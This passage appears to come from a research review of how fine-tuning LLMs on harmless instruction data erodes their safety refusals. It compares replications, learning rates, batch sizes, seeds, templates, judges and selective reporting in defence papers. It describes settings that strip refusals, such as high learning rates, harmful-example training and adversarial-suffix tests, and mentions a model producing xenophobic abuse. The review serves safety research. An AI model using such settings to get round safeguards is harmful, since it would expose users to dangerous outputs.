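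General instruction datasets also differ in how much they erode safety. In *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning*, Kim, Kwak and colleagues (2025) trained Llama-2-7b-Chat on three of them and measured the share of AdvBench answers without a refusal phrase. The share was 15.96% after training on Dolly and 18.46% after Alpaca. After Orca, a Microsoft dataset with detailed explanations, it was 0% with 15,000 examples and 0.19% with 50,000. They conclude that not every dataset brings a safety risk.

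AdvBench may have missed the damage, as it did when Lyu and colleagues trained the same model on OpenOrca, an open dataset of the same kind. A near-zero result on AdvBench is therefore weak evidence that Orca is harmless, though Orca may well be less harmful than Alpaca.

### Does the ranking of examples hold up?

Wang and colleagues tested whether risk scores work across a whole dataset, not just for the worst 100 examples. They ranked Dolly and Alpaca by several published methods, drew five groups of 1,000 examples from top to bottom of each ranking, and trained a separate model on each group. If a ranking is good, the models' harmfulness should fall steadily from the first group to the last.

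Their own method also relies on directions in the space of weights. They trained one copy of the model on unsafe answers and another on human preferences for safe ones, then subtracted the original weights from each to get a danger direction *d* and a safety direction *s*. If *u* is the change that one training example would make to the weights, rescaled to a standard length, the example's risk is

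⟨*u*, *d*⟩ − ⟨*u*, *s*⟩,

added up over the weight matrices that LoRA modifies. The table shows the percentage of unsafe answers, as judged by Llama Guard 3, after Llama-2-7b-Chat had trained on each Dolly group.

| Ranking method | Highest risk | Second | Third | Fourth | Lowest risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| He and colleagues, gradient | 22.4 | 4.4 | 4.7 | 2.0 | 11.8 |
| He and colleagues, internal state | 13.3 | 10.4 | 5.8 | 0.6 | 10.6 |
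| Wang and colleagues, danger direction from BeaverTails | 45.3 | 14.7 | 5.5 | 2.6 | 0.4 |

Across three models and two datasets, the gradient ranking by He and colleagues produced a steady fall in one of six cases, and their ranking by internal state did so in none. The new method, tested with two versions of the danger direction, did so in ten of twelve. The comparison is slightly unfair to the older methods, because He and colleagues designed them to pick out a small set of extreme examples, which they clearly did.

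The last row matters most for the unprotected baselines. Its five runs used the same model, number of examples, training settings, test and judge, and every example came from a dataset that customers regard as harmless. The results still ranged from 0.4% to 45.3%. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the same method gave 79.8% for the riskiest group and 4.7% for the safest.

Random samples of 1,000 should differ far less, because each would mix risky and safe examples. The choice of examples therefore better explains gaps between datasets, or between random and filtered data, than it explains gaps between two teams that both sampled Alpaca at random.

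### Updates, learning rate and batch size

The two closest experiments, by Qi and colleagues and by Hsu and colleagues, used the same model and almost the same Alpaca examples but very different amounts of training. The numbers of weight updates (examples ÷ batch size × epochs) were:

- Qi and colleagues: 50,098 ÷ 128 × 1 ≈ 391 updates at a learning rate of 2×10⁻⁵
- Hsu and colleagues: 49,898 ÷ 5 × 5 = 49,898 updates at a learning rate of 5×10⁻⁵

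The second run made about 128 times as many updates at 2.5 times the learning rate, but the mean harmfulness grade rose only 1.6 times as much.

Hsu and colleagues, however, used LoRA and added small matrices to only two of the weight matrices in each attention layer, so the learning rates in the two runs aren't directly comparable. The LoRA run in the 2023 study is a fairer comparison. At a batch size of 16, it made about 3,100 updates per epoch at a learning rate of 10⁻⁴, and 25.2% of the model's answers received a grade of 5. If that run lasted one epoch, Hsu and colleagues made 16 times as many updates at half the learning rate. Their share was probably about 25% to 27%, so the extra training seems to have added very little.

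Other evidence is mixed on whether longer training erodes safety more. Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B for ten epochs on Alpaca samples of different sizes, at a very low learning rate of 5×10⁻⁶. The model's answers ended with a safety score of 3.8 with 3,000 examples and −0.3 with 50,000, where higher is safer. The larger sample also meant more updates, about 62,500 compared with 3,750. But when Kim and colleagues trained Llama-2-7b-Chat on Dolly for more epochs at a learning rate of 2×10⁻⁵, the rate of harmful answers fell from 15.56% to 8.56%. At 5×10⁻⁵, the rate stayed high however long they trained.

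A possible explanation for some of these results is that refusals survive as long as the weights stay within a region around their aligned values, which some researchers call a safety basin. A high learning rate could move the weights out of it within a few dozen updates, after which more training would make little difference. With a low rate, the weights might take thousands of updates to leave the region, or never leave it.

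Wang and colleagues saw something like this when they tracked Qwen3-8B during training on 5,000 Dolly examples. While the weights covered most of the distance towards the danger direction, the safety score dropped only from about 5 to 4. It then fell below 1, even though the weights were moving more slowly.

Kim and colleagues found a similar threshold without any training. They added random noise to the weights of Llama-2-7b-Chat and saw refusals disappear at a noise level that reduced general ability only slightly. Random noise has no preferred direction, so moving the weights far enough in almost any direction may remove refusals. But a threshold like this doesn't explain why training for more epochs on Dolly made the model safer again.

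Three teams have reported the result of training Llama-2-7b-Chat on the full Alpaca dataset and testing it on AdvBench with a keyword list. Their settings partly explain why the results differ.

| Team | Learning rate | Batch size | Updates per epoch | Not refused, after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qi and colleagues | 2×10⁻⁵ | 128 | 391 | 5.2% |
| Kim and colleagues | 2×10⁻⁵ | 16 | about 3,100 | 18.5% |
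| He and colleagues | 5×10⁻⁵ in their small runs | 128 | about 390 | 43.6% |

Before fine-tuning, the model scored 0% in the 2023 study and 0.2% in the tests by He and colleagues. Kim and colleagues don't report a starting rate, but theirs was probably close to zero too. They used batches an eighth the size of those used by Qi and colleagues, and the harm they measured was three and a half times as high. If He and colleagues also used a learning rate of 5×10⁻⁵ for the full dataset, that higher rate probably explains much of their result. Both patterns match what Qi and colleagues found when they varied batch size and learning rate.

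Smaller batches do not always cause more harm. *Benign Samples Matter!* (Guan, Hu and colleagues, 2025) trained a model on 100 Dolly examples selected for their damaging effect, and harm peaked at batch sizes between 10 and 20. Harm levelled off once the learning rate went above 5×10⁻⁵.

### How far can better settings reduce erosion?

Kim and colleagues argue that poor training settings cause much of the erosion that other researchers blame on harmless data. They varied the learning rate, the batch size, the number of epochs and gradient accumulation, which combines several small batches into one update and so works much like a larger batch. When gentler settings slowed learning, they trained for longer. The table compares ordinary fine-tuning with their best settings on AdvBench.

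| Model | Data | Ordinary settings | Best settings | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Dolly | 15.96% | 4.62% | 71% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Alpaca | 18.46% | 8.08% | 56% |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | Dolly | 63.46% | 13.27% | 79% |
| Phi-3 (3B) | Dolly | 49.04% | 18.27% | 63% |

If the Llama model started near zero, better settings removed more than half of its erosion on both datasets. Kim and colleagues say customers can "largely" avoid safety problems this way. That is reasonable for Llama on Dolly but too optimistic for Phi-3, which still answered 18% of the requests.

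The improvement was also smaller on WildJailbreak, a harder set of disguised harmful requests, where the Llama model went only from 57.50% to 48.85%. The better settings also lowered the model's score on harmless requests from the same collection, from 80.48% to 74.76%.

Kim and colleagues report that usefulness stayed about the same, but they compare fine-tuned models only with each other. On MT-Bench, their Dolly model scored 4.46 out of 10 with ordinary training settings and 4.89 with the best ones. Hsu and colleagues measured 6.31 for Llama-2-7b-Chat before any fine-tuning. The graders differed, so the comparison is rough, but both Dolly models seem to have been worse assistants than the original.

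Ordinary LoRA did slightly better on Dolly than the best full-parameter settings, at 3.72%. Guo and colleagues also found that LoRA usually did less damage than full-parameter training, although the LoRA run in the 2023 study did more. The choice of method probably matters less than how much it changes the model at a particular learning rate and batch size.

Gentle training settings do not preserve safety for every model and task. Even at a learning rate of 2×10⁻⁵, Mistral became substantially less safe in Zhang and colleagues' runs, and Llama-3.2-3B lost most of its refusals when Seth and colleagues trained it on code.

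Finding good settings takes many trial runs, as Kim and colleagues acknowledge, and a customer would need to test safety after each one. Most customers probably choose settings for task performance alone, if they adjust them at all. Unprotected baselines with ordinary settings may therefore be closer to what customers do than the best-tuned baselines, even though they show more erosion than fine-tuning has to cause.

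### Seeds, repeated tests and temperature

To measure how much the results vary by chance, Fraser and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B on Dolly and on an Alpaca sample of the same size (14,624 examples each). They used five seeds for each combination of model and dataset and saved the model after each of five epochs, which gave 100 checkpoints (2 models × 2 datasets × 5 seeds × 5 epochs). A control experiment with Llama on two datasets added another 50.

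All the runs used LoRA, a learning rate of 2×10⁻⁵ and a batch size of 64, which gave about 229 updates per epoch. The score was the share of the 440 unsafe requests in *SORRY-Bench* that the model fulfilled.

The gap between seeds was widest for Llama on Dolly, where results ranged from 0.73 to 0.82, a standard deviation of about four points.

Testing the same model twice can also give different scores when the temperature is above 0. Fraser and colleagues tested the original models and one fine-tuned version of each combination five times at a temperature of 0.7. The scores of the fine-tuned models generally varied more than those of the originals.

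One fine-tuned Llama model produced a rebuke of the user in one test and xenophobic abuse in another when asked for the meanest possible message about Asian students. A single set of answers could make such a model look safer or more dangerous than it is.

Raising the temperature from 0 to 0.7 increased the average harmfulness of the Llama models in every comparison but had no clear effect on the Mistral models. Even for the Llama models, the ranges across seeds overlapped so much that a team that trained only one model per setting could have found the opposite. Differences in temperature between papers are therefore unlikely to explain gaps of tens of points.

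Training on Dolly also made Mistral's answers to the hate-speech requests it fulfilled more toxic on average and more variable in toxicity. Llama fulfilled more of these requests as training went on, but the average toxicity of its answers hardly changed.

In the control experiment, Llama was trained on its own answers and became only slightly more harmful. The experiment used the same LoRA method and 4-bit weight compression as the main runs, with five seeds per dataset. Llama already assigned fairly high probability to its own answers, so training on them presumably changed its weights very little.

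These results may not carry over directly to chat models. Fraser and colleagues seem to have started from plain pretrained releases, and a firmly aligned model's scores could vary more or less between seeds. Repeats are rare because of their cost. In the GPT-4o-mini test, one fine-tuning run cost $37.95 on Dolly and $17.42 on Alpaca, so they repeated the training only on Alpaca.

### Is the seed more important than the template?

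In the GSM8K runs by Lyu and colleagues, erosion differed by 33 points between templates, which is clearly more than variation between seeds would explain. The standard deviation between seeds was 0.8 to 3.7 points when training and test templates matched, so the template effect was about nine times the largest standard deviation.

Seeds may matter much more on Alpaca than on GSM8K. He et al. trained on the same full Alpaca dataset five times and got an average of 34.6%, with a standard deviation of 9.2 points. If that figure is typical, the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of √2 × 9.2, or 13 points. A gap of up to 26 points between two teams with identical settings could then plausibly be due to chance, compared with about 10 points for the largest standard deviation on GSM8K.

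By this standard, the earlier gap of 7.9 points between Qi and colleagues and *SaLoRA* on Alpaca could easily be chance. The gap between 5.2% and 43.6% on AdvBench is too large to be chance, at about four times its standard error even if the 2023 run varied as much between seeds as the runs by He and colleagues did.

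## How independent are these replications, and are they tilted?

The replications are less independent than one might assume from the number of papers. Several of the runs closest to the 2023 experiment share an author, a dataset or a list of test requests with it. The near-null results of *Vaccine*, *Lisa* and *Booster* are also not independent of each other, because one group produced all three with the same classifier. The incentives in defence research probably also make typical erosion look somewhat larger than it is. Neither problem seems big enough to have created the effect.

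### People, data, code and judges

Replications can be independent in some ways and not in others. Separate teams are less likely to share assumptions and motives. Separate datasets protect against an oddity in one file, separate code protects against a bug, and separate judges protect against a common scoring error. The table shows what some of the later experiments share with the 2023 study.

| Later work | People | Training data | Test requests | Judge |
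|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hsu and colleagues | Pin-Yu Chen | The same filtered Alpaca file | The same 330 requests | GPT-4 grades |
| Qi, Panda and colleagues | Xiangyu Qi | None | The same 330 requests | GPT-4 Turbo, grade 5 |
| He and colleagues | Peter Henderson | Alpaca and Dolly | AdvBench | GPT-3.5, grade 5 |
| Lyu and colleagues | None, but a shared university | None | AdvBench, plus a new list | GPT-4, grade 5 |
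| Fraser and colleagues | None | The same filtered Alpaca and Dolly files | SORRY-Bench | SORRY-Bench evaluator |
| Ruellan and Benavides-Prado | None | None | None | None |
| *Vaccine*, *Lisa* and *Booster* on SST-2 | None | None | None | None |

The closest replication, by Hsu and colleagues, overlaps with the original in every column. Both teams also used Meta's official fine-tuning scripts. Most of this overlap is unavoidable, because a direct replication needs the original materials. But if something peculiar to the 330 requests or the Alpaca file exaggerated erosion in the original, this replication would have exaggerated it too.

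Lyu and colleagues did not work on the 2023 study, but most of them were at Princeton, as were three of the 2023 authors. They also wrote their own test list after reading in the 2023 study that safety eroded more for some categories of request than for others. Working at the same university makes it more likely that the two teams talked to each other and learned the same habits, though it doesn't make a result wrong.

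Fraser and colleagues, at Canada's National Research Council, downloaded the filtered training files from the 2023 study, though they otherwise look like outsiders. SORRY-Bench's lead author, Tinghao Xie, was also a lead author of the 2023 study. Three of the four researchers on Vishnubhotla and colleagues' later study of capability had worked with Fraser, so that study and Fraser's are best treated as coming from one team.

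Ruellan and Benavides-Prado provide the most clearly independent replication, since they used none of the 2023 study's data, requests or judge. Their Llama-3 model still lost 27.7 points of safety on average after three tasks. This result is better evidence of whether the effect holds outside the original setup than several more runs on the 330 requests would be.

The Georgia Tech papers are independent of the 2023 study but not of one another. *Vaccine* and *Lisa* both took their test requests, their classifier and the safe answers used for alignment from BeaverTails. *Booster* did the same, except that it used an enriched version of the safe answers. According to Huang and colleagues, the classifier labels 7.71% of harmful material harmless. Errors of this kind affect all three papers in the same way.

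### Did anyone copy a baseline?

The main results show no sign of copying between papers. Hsu and colleagues must have fine-tuned their own model on Alpaca, because its mean grade is much higher than that of the 2023 model. The Georgia Tech group also seems to have rerun its comparisons for each paper, since the clean score for the Vaccine defence is 42.4 in *Vaccine*, 26.6 in *Lisa* and 1.3 in *Booster*.

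Repetition within a paper is easier to find. *Lisa* prints the same row of undefended scores in three tables: the main comparison, a test of the method's components and a test of Lisa combined with Vaccine. *Booster* prints its undefended score of 33.7 in four tables. This is normal practice, but anyone who collected results table by table would count one training run three or four times. *Booster* also appears to include a real rerun. It reports a score of 31.8 with the defence's step size set to zero, which should turn the method into ordinary fine-tuning. The two nominally identical runs therefore differ by 1.9 points.

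Later papers use the group's experimental design. *Antibody*, from March 2026, and *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026), from November, describe the undefended run, Vaccine, Booster and Lisa in nearly the same words. *Adaptive Defense against Harmful Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models* (2025) says that its baselines "basically follow" the original papers' configurations. None of this implies that the numbers were copied. *Safety-Aligned Weights Are Not Enough* (2025) reports error margins for Vaccine, Lisa and Booster that the original papers did not, which suggests fresh runs. But fresh runs with the same settings will still be affected by any weakness in those settings.

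### Why ten related runs count for less than ten separate ones

Suppose a run's error has two parts, one that it shares with related runs (from the judge, say) and one of its own (from the seed). Averaging many runs shrinks the second part but leaves the first untouched. If the shared part has variance τ² and each run's own part has variance σ², the average of *n* runs has variance

τ² + σ²/*n*.

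Take a standard deviation of 5 points for each part, purely as an illustration. A single run then has a typical error of √50, or 7.1 points. The average of ten fully separate runs would have an error of 2.2 points, but the average of ten related runs has an error of 5.2. The general formula for how many separate runs *n* related ones are worth is

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ),

where ρ is the shared fraction of the variance. Here ρ is 0.5, so the ten runs are worth about 1.8 separate ones, and even a thousand would be worth fewer than two.

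Nobody has measured ρ for these experiments, but the formula suggests that some large counts of results are weaker evidence than they look. *SaLoRA* reports 24 Alpaca results, all above the starting rate, but they come from one team, one dataset, one judge and about 150 test requests. They are much weaker evidence than the same finding from 24 teams would be. The same problem affects the null results, because *Vaccine*, *Lisa* and *Booster* used the same film reviews, low learning rate and classifier. Together they are fairly good evidence that this kind of training leaves refusals intact, but they don't amount to three separate demonstrations that benign fine-tuning is safe.

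Shared error is a bigger problem for the size of the effect than for its direction. If a judge overstates harm equally before and after training, the error cancels when one score is subtracted from the other. The judge would show erosion where there was none only if its error grew during fine-tuning. That can happen with keyword lists and one-letter answers, but it is unlikely to explain large rises in measured harm under several different kinds of judge.

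### Does a defence need a failing baseline?

A defence can show almost no benefit if the unprotected model stays safe. Authors might therefore pick models, data and settings for which ordinary fine-tuning does a lot of damage. They might also leave out experiments that showed little damage. Neither requires dishonesty. A team that wants to know whether its method works has a good reason to test it where an unprotected model becomes less safe.

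*Safe LoRA* shows how much the choice of model can affect the improvement a defence reports. On Alpaca, the unprotected Llama-2 model answered 86.67% of requests by the keyword count and the protected one 6.67%, an improvement of 80 points. Hsu and colleagues left out a Llama-3 run because safety had barely fallen. A defence could have improved that result by at most about 10 points, since the rate started at about 7% and rose by about 3 points.

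This is selection by outcome. The table includes only one model for Alpaca, so the average erosion there is 83.6 percentage points. If the omitted model's rise was 3 points, including it would lower the average to about 43.

The same paper has an example of the other kind of selection, though in an attack experiment. Hsu and colleagues trained Llama-3 on 100 harmful examples with the settings they had used for Llama-2, and found its alignment harder to remove. They raised the learning rate to 10⁻³, twenty times the Llama-2 value, and the unprotected model then answered 94.85% of the requests. The change is defensible because an attacker would do the same, but they made it because the unprotected model hadn't failed badly enough.

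In the team's favour, they told readers about the missing Alpaca run and declined to raise the learning rate there just to get a dramatic number. They also printed clean runs that didn't help their case. After Llama-3 had trained on dialogue summaries, the defence improved its rate from 7.27% to 6.97%, a difference of one request out of 330. The omission is evidence that outcomes influence what goes into a table, but it doesn't suggest that the team tried to mislead readers.

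### How much could selection inflate the numbers?

Lyu and colleagues published every result from their five-template experiment, so we can calculate how much selective reporting would distort the average. Erosion on DirectHarm4 averaged 27.5 points across the templates. Reporting only the worst template would give 41.7 points and overstate the average by half, while reporting only the mildest would give 8.3 and understate it by 70%.

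A team could get most of the inflation without trying all five templates. The next table shows what happens if a team tries a random selection of them and publishes only the result with the most erosion. The figures are averages over every possible selection.

| Templates tried | Average published erosion | Overstatement |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27.5 | None |
| 2 | 36.5 | 33% |
| 3 | 40.2 | 46% |
| 5 | 41.7 | 51% |

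Trying a second template and keeping the worse result therefore adds 9 points. The choice of test list matters too. On AdvBench, the same five models' erosion averages only 4.0 points, so a team that chose both the template and the list could publish erosion of anywhere from 0.1 to 41.7 points.

No template is the worst on every test. Plain chat had the least erosion on both DirectHarm4 and AdvBench. On a third test, which adds a computed string of characters to each request to trick the model into answering, plain chat lost 32.7 points, one point more than the Alpaca chat template. A team that saw its results before choosing a template could therefore justify almost any of them.

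These averages weight every template equally, but customers don't use the templates equally, so 27.5 is not an estimate of what happens in practice. The example also involves real differences between settings, and selecting among results that differ only by chance has a much smaller effect. If fine-tuning had no effect and each measured change had a typical error of 5 points, as estimated earlier for a single run, the worst of five runs would show about 6 points of erosion on average, and the worst of twenty about 9. Many of the published rises are above 20 points. Selective reporting could have made a real effect look bigger or more common, but it could hardly have produced these rises from noise alone.

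The starting rate causes a subtler tilt. Replications need an aligned model, which answers few harmful requests, so its rate has plenty of room to rise and almost none to fall. All eight of Eiras and colleagues' Llama-2 models improved on HarmQ, for example, but none could improve on HarmI, where the rate started at zero. This alone will tilt a tally of rises and falls towards rises, although by small amounts.

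### Evidence against a consistent tilt

The clean-data results in the Georgia Tech papers count against a tilt. The group reported almost no erosion without a defence, and in two papers its own defence did slightly worse than no defence (34.9 against 34.6 for Lisa, and 1.9 against 1.3 for Booster). *Vaccine* also chose a low learning rate, whereas a team looking for a dramatic baseline would have chosen a high one.

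But this evidence is weaker than it looks. Vaccine, Lisa and Booster defend against harmful data in a customer's upload, and the undefended models did fail once such data were present. Showing that those models stay safe after fine-tuning on clean data does not weaken the case for these defences, and may strengthen it by showing that the harmful examples are to blame. The incentive to find erosion on harmless data applies instead to papers that propose defences against it, such as those by Hsu and colleagues and by Lyu and colleagues.

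Lyu and colleagues' paper is therefore the better test. They chose the learning rate and number of epochs for mathematical accuracy, using the plain chat template, which turned out to have the least erosion on their main test list. They then published results for all five templates, along with runs in which harm fell. Their choice of test list favours finding damage, but they say so and print the much lower AdvBench rates beside it.

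Qi and colleagues had their own incentive to report high rates, because the headline claim of their 2023 study was that fine-tuning compromises safety. But they used the officially recommended settings for their main Llama result and reported the higher rates from harsher settings in a secondary experiment.

Fraser and colleagues had no defence to promote, and harm still rose in every run of their two open models. This supports the view that defence authors did not invent the effect, though the support would be stronger if those models had clearly been aligned to begin with.

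Vishnubhotla and colleagues had no defence to promote either, and they found much less erosion by the end of training. Three people worked on both studies, so a difference in motive is unlikely to explain the contrast. The choice of models, tasks and stopping point seems to matter more than whether the researchers have a defence to promote.

They also call the experimental settings in earlier work "limited and seemingly random", which is not an accusation of bias. *SaLoRA* and *Safe LoRA*, for instance, differ in the layers they train, the LoRA rank, the learning rate, the number of epochs, the test requests and the judge. Arbitrary choices don't by themselves push results in one direction, but they make selection hard to detect because readers have no standard set-up to compare against.

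Unequal tuning is another possible source of tilt. *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks* (2026) describes a search over eight settings for Vaccine and sixteen for Booster, while the unprotected run uses only "standard SFT pipelines" (ordinary supervised fine-tuning). Tuning the rival defences is fair to them, and an attacker has no reason to tune for safety. But in a benign experiment, the same practice would compare a tuned defence with a customer who tuned nothing. Kim and colleagues' results with gentler settings suggest that an untuned baseline can make fine-tuning look more damaging than it has to be.

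Zhang and colleagues suspect the opposite tilt, that earlier studies of single-task training understated some of the danger because they used cautious settings. They have a defence to promote, so some caution is warranted, but their argument is sound within its limits.

Selection can also happen when people cite results. In *Fundamental Safety-Capability Trade-offs in Fine-tuning Large Language Models*, Chen, Shen and colleagues (2025) open their theoretical analysis by saying that researchers have observed that fine-tuning for capability "inevitably compromises safety". The first author, Pin-Yu Chen, also co-wrote the 2023 study and *Safe LoRA*, in which a Gemma model became very slightly safer after clean fine-tuning. Of the 91 results compared earlier, 25 showed no rise of more than one point, so the accurate word would have been "often" rather than "inevitably".
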